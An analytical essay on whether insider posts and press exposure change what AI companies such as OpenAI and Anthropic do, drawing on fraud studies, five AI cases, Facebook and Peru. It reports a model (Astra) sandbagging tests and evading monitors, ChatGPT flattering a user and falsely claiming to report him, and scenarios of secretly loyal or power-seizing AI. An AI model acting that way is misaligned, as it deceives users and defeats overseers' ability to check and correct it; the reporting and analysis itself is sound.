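Readers also have less reason to trust an anonymous post, since anyone can open an account and claim to work at Anthropic. A reporter can confirm that a source works there and tell readers so without naming her, and a shield law may help the reporter protect her identity. An anonymous poster could be exposed if the platform has records that identify her and a court orders it to hand them over.

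Suppose the engineer from the earlier example posts her email showing that executives released a model before a safety test had finished. She could have it online within hours, in her own words. But if another team had completed the test, she would learn this from the company's reply, after thousands of people had repeated her mistake. A reporter who asked the company for comment would probably have found out before publication. However, the reporter might take two months over the story or decide not to run it, and the company could release another model in the meantime.

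Speed matters less for someone like Coxon, whose warning concerned the next few years. Control was the greater advantage for him, because no editor cut his appeal to other researchers and his post did not end with a company spokesperson's response.

Reach is the hardest part to plan for. Coxon's thread had 115 million views when Axios interviewed him and 169 million by 13 September. Leike's had 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter had about a million in its first two days. Most posts by departing employees reach far fewer people. View counts overstate the number of readers, because X counts a view whenever the post appears to a logged-in user, and one person can generate several. The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but it was probably counting views.

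### What the sceptics say

Some sceptics see talk of extinction as marketing, because it makes the product sound all-powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) had already linked their warnings to Wall Street in June. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

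The charge has some force against chief executives, who benefit if investors think their models are powerful and if new rules hold back smaller rivals. It is weaker against Coxon, who left before his Anthropic equity vested and was calling for a possible ban on improving the product. His remaining OpenAI equity does little to explain why he posted a thread accusing OpenAI of failing to grasp the danger.

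Self-selection is a better objection. Employees who are calm about AI don't resign in public, so a reader who follows such posts will overestimate how frightened the staff are. Axios listed four senior people in ethics and safety who had recently left OpenAI, but a departure alone doesn't show whether the person was worried. The July letter is a partial answer, because 1,100 signatures are harder to dismiss than one resignation. But its signers were also self-selected, and they asked for tools to slow development, a much milder position than Coxon's. An anonymous survey of all the staff at one company would be better evidence than the letter or the resignation posts.

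An insider who posts a warning also depends on an algorithm to show it to people. Lichtenberg noted that more senior people had been saying much the same as Coxon since 2023, with far less effect. He drew on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can start one. He also thought the public was more willing to listen in September 2026 because opinion had turned against data centres. Musk owns X, and his AI company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public evidence that X promoted the thread, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

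Lichtenberg himself replies that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon. Newspapers also choose stories partly for the attention they will get, but an editor can explain the choice, while an algorithm's ranking is much harder to question.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had alarmed the public without telling people what to do. Coxon had mentioned agreements between companies and a temporary ban, but not who would enforce them. An interviewer can press for that kind of detail.

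### Using both

Coxon posted his warning online and also spoke to the press, and the reporting added useful detail to his thread. Axios got him to explain how long he had worked at Anthropic, what equity he had kept and what he had not seen there, none of which he had posted. The Associated Press also asked him for comment but got no reply, so its readers learned less about him than Axios readers did.

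A post can also lead a reporter to documents, as Kokotajlo's comments on LessWrong may have done for Piper. Reporters who read Coxon's thread knew that some of Anthropic's staff shared his fears, and had three names to start with. Nobody has shown that the thread prompted the Axios story on unreleased models two months later.

An insider's post can also build on a reporter's story. In August 2025 The New York Times described how Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, had spent three weeks convinced by ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Adler obtained the full transcript from Brooks and analysed it in his newsletter that October. He ran classifiers that OpenAI had helped to develop on a sample of 200 of the chatbot's messages, and more than 85% of them showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. He also noticed that ChatGPT falsely told Brooks it had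 reported the conversation to OpenAI. Adler knew what to look for from his time at the company, and he could use the transcript without leaking anything because it belonged to Brooks.

An insider who wants to criticise her company publicly and also leak a document risks suspicion if she does them close together, in either order. Once she has criticised the company under her own name, investigators will suspect her first when any document leaks, even if somebody else leaked it. If she gives the document to a reporter and resigns in public a week later, the company may also suspect her. A gap of several months would make the two harder to connect.

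## How often, and how fast, does press exposure change what a company does?

Press exposure can change what a company does within days. But researchers know much more about how often reporters uncover wrongdoing than about how often the wrongdoing then stops. The evidence on AI companies comes from a handful of cases, nearly all at OpenAI. Only one of the five best-known cases led to a quick and clear correction.

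### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found the cases mainly through shareholder lawsuits, left out weak suits, and identified who first revealed each fraud. Employees revealed 17%, the media 13% (about 28 cases), industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

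These figures support an insider's decision to go to a reporter, with some cautions. Dyck and colleagues found that reputation was generally a weak motive for exposing fraud, except for journalists in large cases. A reporter can make a name by exposing OpenAI, but has less to gain from exposing a small AI company that few readers know. Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

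In an earlier draft, Dyck and colleagues found that people with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards. Few people outside an AI company have a duty to look for unsafe practices, so employees and reporters probably matter more in exposing them than in exposing accounting fraud.

Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, examined 263 companies that the SEC had pursued for accounting violations between 1987 and 2002. In 75 cases, or 29%, the press had published the allegation before the SEC or the company announced it. Often reporters were repeating allegations from an analyst, an auditor or a lawsuit. Those articles gave investors no new information, but articles based on original analysis did. Work that drew largely on non-public sources made up just over 10% of cases,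 according to Talking Biz News' *Nice odds if you can get them*. It quotes a sceptic who calculated that the whole business press was exposing about five companies a year out of more than 5,000, and who thought a dishonest chief executive would consider those odds good.

Neither study can show how often a story leads to change, because the researchers selected cases in which somebody had already acted. Every company in Miller's sample had faced SEC action, so it excludes stories that regulators ignored. Frauds that nobody discovered are missing too. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds are discovered. They based this on companies that had to change auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, because those companies came under unusually close scrutiny.

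### Whether the wrongdoing stops

In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) collected cases in which Russian companies had abused their shareholders between 1999 and 2002, for example by issuing cheap new shares to insiders. They then checked which abuses the companies later reversed. Coverage in the British and American press made a reversal more likely.

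Simply comparing abuses that got coverage with those that didn't would have been misleading, because newspapers may prefer stories that look likely to get results. The researchers therefore used the holdings of Hermitage, an investment fund that fed stories to foreign reporters about companies whose shares it owned. Hermitage had chosen its holdings at the start of the period, before the abuses it complained about, so its portfolio affected which abuses got coverage for reasons that had little to do with how easy they were to reverse. Coverage still had an effect when measured this way. But Hermitage also pressed companies directly, so some of that effect might have come from the fund's own pressure.

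The study suggests that stories worked partly by hurting companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing Russian regulators to act. AI companies also depend on outside investors. But Hermitage was a professional investor with research staff and money at stake, which few insiders can match. It is also easier to tell whether a company has reversed a share issue than whether it has improved its safety culture.

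In 2006 and 2007 The Wall Street Journal, building on research by the finance professor Erik Lie, showed that many companies had backdated executives' stock options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the shares were cheaper. A study of the shareholder lawsuits that followed, described by Tippie College of Business (2021), concluded that media coverage is an important part of holding executives accountable. Like the older fraud studies, it concerns wrongs that the law already recognised.

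Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) found in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* that after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby company facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. This design captures misconduct that the newspaper had been preventing without writing about it, which a list of published stories would miss.

Publicity can also change companies that nobody has exposed. From 2009, the American workplace safety agency issued press releases about facilities whose fines passed a threshold. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared cases just above and just below that threshold. It found that a press release improved compliance at other facilities nearby as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Johnson thought employers were mainly trying to avoid trouble with their own workers. Anthropic may have reacted similarly when it began removing its nondisparagement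 terms soon after OpenAI did, before any reporter had written about Anthropic's terms.

### Five AI cases

In the table, the clock starts when the main story or post appeared and stops at the company's first public answer on the substance.

| Case | First answer | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity clawback (Vox, 17 May 2024) | Within a day | OpenAI released most former staff from nondisparagement terms after six days, and promised equal access to share sales in June | Confidentiality agreements stayed in force |
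| Compute promise (Fortune, 21 May 2024) | 71 days | OpenAI said the promise covered safety work across the company | It published no figures, and gave no sign of more compute for the original problem |
| Altman's firing (New Yorker, early December 2023) | About 14 weeks | Nothing that can be traced to the press | Altman is still chief executive |
| Astra's design (The Information, 1 September 2026) | About four hours | OpenAI explained more, and fired three researchers 30 days later | It released the model on 3 September |
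| Coxon's thread (X, 8 September 2026) | Four days | Amodei and Altman backed slower development and promised access for outside evaluators | Both companies went on building more capable models |

Some of the changes would probably have happened without any publicity. The response in the third row is the WilmerHale summary, but Altman had agreed to an inquiry as part of his return, before the New Yorker's account appeared. Amodei and Altman had been moving towards a slowdown before Coxon posted. paddo calculated that Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's in 2024, but we can't tell from view counts how much of the change the thread caused.

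Astra shows how easily a story can get too much credit. On 3 September, two days after The Information's report, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, when researchers pushed it to evade them. It could also sometimes get past the monitors when told to carry out sabotage. The overview also reported that Astra was better aligned overall than its predecessor. The findings about evading monitors were more alarming than most of what The Information had published, but OpenAI must have run most of those tests before the story came out.

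OpenAI was already cautious about Astra before the report. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was pausing the model's development over its hacking ability, and said this might be the first such step by a leading AI company. In late September OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). There is no public evidence that The Information or Coxon prompted the second decision, though the dates alone might suggest it.

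The report probably did lead Pachocki to publish an explanation sooner. Constantin noted that Pachocki, in his first reply, had promised to write more about monitoring. Four days later he published an essay conceding that OpenAI's ability to rely on models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He blamed the mixing of private reasoning with communication that OpenAI has to supervise, the models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning, and better early training, which lets them do more without writing anything. He did not list recurrent depth, the technique the story was about.

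### Cheap corrections and expensive ones

OpenAI quickly corrected the clawback, which rested on a few clauses that Piper had in writing and that the company could give up with little loss. The share sale rules followed the same pattern, and OpenAI changed them 13 days after CNBC described them.

When Reuters asked Meta about a document that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the offending passages before the story ran. Measuring response time from publication misses corrections like this one, which a company makes because a reporter has asked for comment.

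The compute promise would have cost much more to keep, since the same chips could have trained or run products. OpenAI ignored Fortune's questions. Five senators repeated them 62 days later, and the company answered in nine days. Like Fortune, the senators could not compel a reply, but they could embarrass the company in Washington, where it was seeking influence over new laws.

Altman's firing suggests that better evidence isn't always enough to change what a company does. The sworn testimony of 2026 was much stronger than the anonymous accounts of December 2023, and Altman kept his job. A clear court finding against him might have had more effect. But replacing a chief executive is much harder for a company than deleting a clause, especially when its staff and investors have already fought to keep him.

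How quickly a company responds to a story is a poor guide to how much the story changes. OpenAI replied to the Astra report in four hours, the fastest response in the table, but changed very little about the model. A company answers quickly when it has something to defend, and this reply was mainly an attempt to calm researchers. The firings a month later were a larger change.

All this rests on five cases, four of which concern only OpenAI. The cases are included because they became famous, so stories that companies ignored and complaints they settled quietly are missing, much as undetected frauds are missing from the economists' samples. The only clear success is the clawback case. The clawback was narrow, well documented and easy to fix, and it made current employees angry about their own pay. Any one of these could have been decisive.

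A different kind of leak would help to separate the effect of documents from the effect of cost. Suppose a reporter obtained a table of OpenAI's compute allocations for 2023, which has not leaked, and it showed the Superalignment team receiving 1%. That wrong would be as well documented as the clawback but far more expensive to put right. If OpenAI then gave safety researchers the missing chips, that would suggest documents matter more than cost, and if it apologised and changed nothing, that would suggest the reverse.

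### The OpenAI Files and the attorneys general

Stories can also matter later, when someone with legal power picks them up. In June 2025 the nonprofit watchdogs the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of concerns about OpenAI's governance, leaders and culture. According to Nolan, it drew on legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports, and much of it had already been published. It included remarks from Karen Hao's reporting, such as Murati telling staff in 2023 that she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

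Collecting old stories helps an official who has to make a decision and hasn't followed the subject for two years, even though it adds no evidence. Two such officials, the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure. They supervise charities, so they could go to court to stop the nonprofit from giving up its assets or its control on bad terms. They could also demand documents, which the Midas Project could not.

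OpenAI made its biggest concession before the *Files* came out. In May 2025 it dropped its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control, saying it did so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Former employees had joined a public appeal to the attorneys general the month before.

News reports did enter the review that September. The attorneys general, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI about the suicide of a young Californian who had talked at length with ChatGPT, and about a murder-suicide in Connecticut that The Wall Street Journal had reported roughly a week earlier. They called the deaths unacceptable and tied them to the restructuring. These stories came from families, court papers and online posts, and did not depend on insiders.

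On 28 October 2025 both officials let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. The nonprofit had to keep control of the board, and directors had to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. OpenAI also agreed to tell Delaware in advance about major changes to its governance. Neither official appears to have said how much the *Files* or earlier reporting influenced these terms. The conditions match several of the complaints about oversight, but they left Altman, the subject of much of the *Files*, in charge.

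The EU's AI Office could use a press story in a more routine way. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Constantin explains that signatories must give the office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The report must cover the company's tests and any outside evaluations, with five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. An official who read The Information's story on Astra could therefore compare it with what OpenAI had filed, which no newsroom could do. It is not public whether anyone at the office did so.

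## Could press exposure stop an AI company leadership that had already entrenched itself?

OpenAI and Anthropic answered their critics partly because their leaders still needed staff, money or goodwill in Washington. A leadership is entrenched when the board, shareholders, staff and government can no longer remove or overrule it in practice. A story about such a leadership would change nothing unless the leaders chose to act on it. No AI company has reached that point, but some have already weakened one or two of the checks on their leaders. Exposure had very different results at Facebook in 2021 and in Peru in 2000, where leaders had disabled some checks but not all.

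### What leaders need other people for

Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and they can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on power, because leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could build systems that were secretly loyal to him and that passed security tests before an army or government used them. Or a few people could keep the strongest abilities, such as hacking and military planning, for themselves. The paper is mainly about seizing a state, but much of its reasoning also applies inside a company.

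The replacement of staff by AI matters most to an insider. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs 400 researchers to build its next model. If half of them walk out over a damaging story, the model may be months late. If AI systems come to do the work of 380, the leaders have to keep only 20 people happy and can choose all of them for their loyalty. There would also be far fewer people who might call a reporter.

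Publicity would also lose some of its force. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup succeeds when soldiers believe other soldiers will go along with it, which helps explain why plotters seize radio stations. A broadcast exposing the plot can break that belief, but it would make no difference to AI systems trained to obey the plotters regardless of what anyone else did.

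A commenter under the report on the forum LessWrong objected that a leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, since he couldn't easily use humans to control it at the same time. This would make it easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. That risk might deter a cautious leader, but one who believed his own company's safety claims would go ahead, and the result could be worse.

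AI systems also run on chips and electricity, which other companies supply. A government that still controlled its police could shut down a data centre. And as long as several companies have models of similar strength, none has the exclusive abilities the report warns about. To preserve that situation, it recommends that companies share their strongest systems with several parties and audit models for secret loyalties, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

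### Researchers' leverage in 2026

For now, AI companies need their researchers badly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that top researchers are so scarce that some received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Researchers and other employees said they had helped to push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers at Anthropic made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

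It is hard to say how much of this the researchers caused, and they have reason to overstate their influence. Other sources told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and wanted to shape rules they now thought inevitable. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which is somewhat better evidence of the researchers' influence because the source disliked the result.

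The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang, even though Korbak and Balesni were well known in their field. A company can lose three researchers much more easily than 300, so a story gives staff the most leverage when it angers many of them at once.

Staff must also want to use their leverage against the leadership. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees, many with equity at stake, used theirs to bring Altman back. A leadership could therefore keep all its researchers and still have little to fear from them.

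### What Anthropic's shareholders can do

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 let the public buy shares in the company but gave them very little control over it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A, which can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote in total. One Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders own, carries the other 50.1%. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires it.

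However, the founders' share decides only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four directors. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Stokel-Walker quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can object when the trust appoints a director or removes one without alleging misconduct, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The company's employees then vote on the question. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee. The company can put her there because Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from its usual rule that the committee be independent,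 according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

Suppose a damaging story set Anthropic's trust against its founders. The trust could count on three board seats and the founders on three, and a staff vote might decide whether the trust got the seventh. The story's most important readers would then be the employees. If AI systems had replaced most of them, a small, carefully chosen group might decide who controlled the board.

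A split among the founders would help the public shareholders. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of the seven agrees how to vote their share, it is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If three founders took each side and one abstained, public shareholders would in effect decide the matter, though they still couldn't choose the trust's directors. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders still couldn't replace most of it in one year.

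Shareholders have some power outside these votes. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An insider's documents could support such a suit, but it would probably take years and end in a payment. Shareholders can also sell their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and pay staff in shares, but a company with plenty of cash can wait for the price to recover.

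Most directors of OpenAI's Foundation also sit on the company's board, which the Foundation can dismiss, but two are more independent. Stokel-Walker reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. A story about a suppressed test result could give Kolter's committee grounds to halt a release, but outsiders don't know whether it would do so against Altman's wishes.

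### The Facebook Files

Mark Zuckerberg already controlled more than half of the votes at Facebook when an insider leaked its internal documents in 2021. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the company's civic integrity team, copied tens of thousands of pages before she left. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing *The Facebook Files* on 13 September, and filed complaints with the SEC. According to one slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Other documents described a programme that exempted millions of prominent users from some of the company's normal enforcement.

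Facebook replied that the Journal had misrepresented the research. It said the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues, and that on most of the other problems in the study, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. That was a reasonable objection to one slide, but it did not refute the other documents.

Haugen had nearly everything a source could want, including documents, a major newspaper and a Senate hearing, where she said there was "no one currently holding Mark accountable but himself".

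Two weeks after the first article, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Zuckerberg kept his job and his voting power. Facebook still had about 1.93 billion daily users at the end of the year, and the company's annual profit rose by 35% to about $39 billion. Facebook also restricted which employees could read internal discussions of platform safety, which reduced the material a future insider could copy.

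Government moved slowly after Haugen testified. More than 40 states sued the company, by then called Meta, in October 2023, two years later. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. A two-year delay would matter more with an AI company whose models were improving quickly, because the company could be much harder to control by the time a case reached court.

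Facebook's users had little reason to leave individually, because their friends were still there. But for now, a business that dislikes one AI company's conduct can usually switch to a rival's model. Switching becomes harder as the business builds its software, records and staff training around one supplier, and it would be impossible if only one company had a model good enough for the work.

A government may also be reluctant to act because it is on the company's side. OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump in 2026, and a White House official told Curi that the company had been an incredible partner. If the executive branch depends on a company for military or intelligence work, a story may embarrass officials without persuading them to investigate. State attorneys general, an opposition party that controls a committee, and foreign governments could still act, so a company would have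 to win over many officials to be safe. Courts are harder to win over but can be too slow, and in Musk's case the jury found that he had sued too late.

Even under its founder's control, the company responded to press coverage by pausing the children's app in 2021 and changing its chatbot rules in 2025, but it could easily do without the app and the old rules.

### The channel Montesinos did not buy

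In Peru, an exposé helped bring down leaders who had corrupted nearly every check on their power. Alberto Fujimori became president in 1990, and his secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed politicians, judges and broadcasters. Montesinos kept their receipts and filmed the payments so that he could threaten anyone who turned on him. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare what he paid each group. Each month he paid less than $300,000 for a majority in Congress, about $250,000 to judges (partly a guess, because some of their records are missing), and more than $3 million to television channels.

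Part of the difference may be that the owners of television channels were already rich. McMillan and Zoido think there were also deeper reasons. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed only ten more votes and could buy the cheapest. But one popular channel could expose him even if he had bought all the others, so each owner could ask a high price. Broadcasting also helps people act together. Someone who suspects the government is corrupt may not protest if she thinks nobody else knows. When everyone has watched the same tape, she knows the others know too.

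Montesinos could also use force. In 1997 Channel 2 reported on his income and on the torture of intelligence agents. The government stripped the channel's main owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his citizenship, and a friendly judge handed control of the channel to other shareholders. This caused protests in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives, so the government could not easily do the same to every channel.

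Montesinos left one small cable station, Channel N, alone. It had only tens of thousands of viewers and belonged to the owners of El Comercio, a financially sound newspaper that valued its reputation. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, held a press conference and played a stolen tape of Montesinos paying another politician, Alberto Kouri, to change sides. Channel N broadcast the tape repeatedly, and the bigger channels followed despite Montesinos's threats. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections, and in November he resigned by fax from Japan.

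Other factors besides the tape helped bring down the regime. Many Peruvians already thought Fujimori had rigged his re-election that May, and he and Montesinos turned on each other, with Fujimori threatening to fire Montesinos and Montesinos hinting that he would release more tapes. But many people had suspected corruption for years, and the regime collapsed only after they saw proof.

Montesinos also relied on a network of more than 1,400 people, and somebody with access to his office took the tape. A leader who could use AI to monitor opponents and manage such deals would need fewer people, and could do without many of the records Montesinos kept to control his accomplices. If Davidson and his co-authors are right, such a leader would be harder to expose and to bring down than Montesinos was.

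### How many newsrooms would a company have to silence?

Economists have modelled the problem that Montesinos faced. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, imagine a corrupt politician and a number of news outlets that all have proof of the corruption. An outlet that publishes gains readers and revenue, but shares them with any others that publish. If all the others keep quiet, a single outlet that breaks the story gets the whole audience. The politician therefore has to pay every outlet as much as it would earn by being the only one to publish. Bribery is worthwhile only if

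n × τ × a ≤ r,

where n is the number of outlets, a is the revenue from having the story alone, and r is what the politician gains by staying in office. The remaining term, τ, is what it costs the politician to get one dollar of benefit to an outlet, counting the legal risk and the trouble of hiding it.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose staying in power is worth $600 million to a company's leaders, the story is worth $10 million to an outlet that has it exclusively, and τ is 3. Silencing one outlet costs $30 million, so the leaders could afford to silence up to 20. If there were 25 outlets, silencing them all would cost $750 million, and the leaders would do better to let the story run.

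In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, silencing the press is more attractive when the gains from holding power (r) are larger and when it is easier to transfer money to outlets (a lower τ). At an AI company, r could be enormous, but τ should also be high, because paying a newspaper for silence is difficult without creating another scandal. A licensing deal could lower τ by providing a legal way to send money, although there is no public evidence that an AI company has used one this way. Besley and Prat also consider subtler methods, such as refusing to give a critical outlet future news.

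The model assumes that every outlet has the evidence. If an insider gives her only copy to one reporter, n is one, and in the example the leaders could bury the story for $30 million. Haugen's documents went to the Journal first, but by late October 2021 a group of 17 American news organisations was publishing stories from them. Buying off any one outlet would then have made little sense. A source who can't safely approach several newsrooms could ask her reporter to share the documents with another outlet if the reporter's editors drop the story.

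Besley and Prat also assume that voters can remove a politician once they know the truth. An entrenched leadership wouldn't need to silence the press, because readers could not act on what they learned. Control of the press matters most while leaders are still entrenching themselves.

### The case for warning early

The best argument for early exposure is that the five groups may lose their power at the same time. An AI system good enough to replace a company's researchers could also make customers dependent on it, and governments might want it for their armies. Leaders whom no one can overrule could rewrite the rules that once restrained them, so the loss might be permanent. A mistaken early warning would also do damage, but people could usually repair it.

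Early warnings are hard to prove. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Readers may stop listening if several early predictions of disaster fail, and each leak gives the company a reason to tighten its security.

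An insider can partly avoid this by exposing changes in who holds power, which produce documents long before they cause harm. She might have minutes showing that executives overruled a safety committee, a draft amendment that weakens the trust, or an instruction to exempt the chief executive's requests from a model's safeguards. A reporter can check any of these much as Piper checked OpenAI's contracts. Evidence that a company was training a model to be secretly loyal to one person would be the most urgent, since the report on coups describes this as a route to power that outsiders might not notice.

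### Signs that exposure no longer works

A story can still have an effect as long as at least one group is able and willing to act on it. The signs that a group is losing its power would differ from group to group.

| Group | Exposure can work while | A sign that it no longer can |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Losing a few hundred researchers would delay the next model | Many researchers leave in protest and the company releases the model on time |
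| Investors and boards | Someone independent of the executives can replace directors | The trust or Foundation sees proof that executives broke safety rules and does nothing |
| Customers | A rival sells a model of similar quality | Large customers object publicly but renew their contracts because they have no alternative |
| Government | An official with legal power doesn't depend on the company | Every agency with authority drops the matter, although the evidence is not in dispute |
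| Courts | A judge can issue an urgent order and the company obeys it | The company ignores an order and nobody enforces it |

None of these signs would be conclusive alone. A board might do nothing because the breach was minor, and a company might release a model on time because it had already finished most of the work. If several of the signs appeared after the same well-documented story, another story would achieve little.

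A lack of scandals would be harder to interpret. In Besley and Prat's extended model, countries without scandals have either a very independent press, which deters misconduct, or a very compliant one, which hides it. A year without scandals at an AI company could likewise mean that its leaders were behaving well, that newsrooms were holding back, or that too few insiders still knew enough to warn anyone. An audit by outsiders with access to the company's records could help distinguish these explanations.
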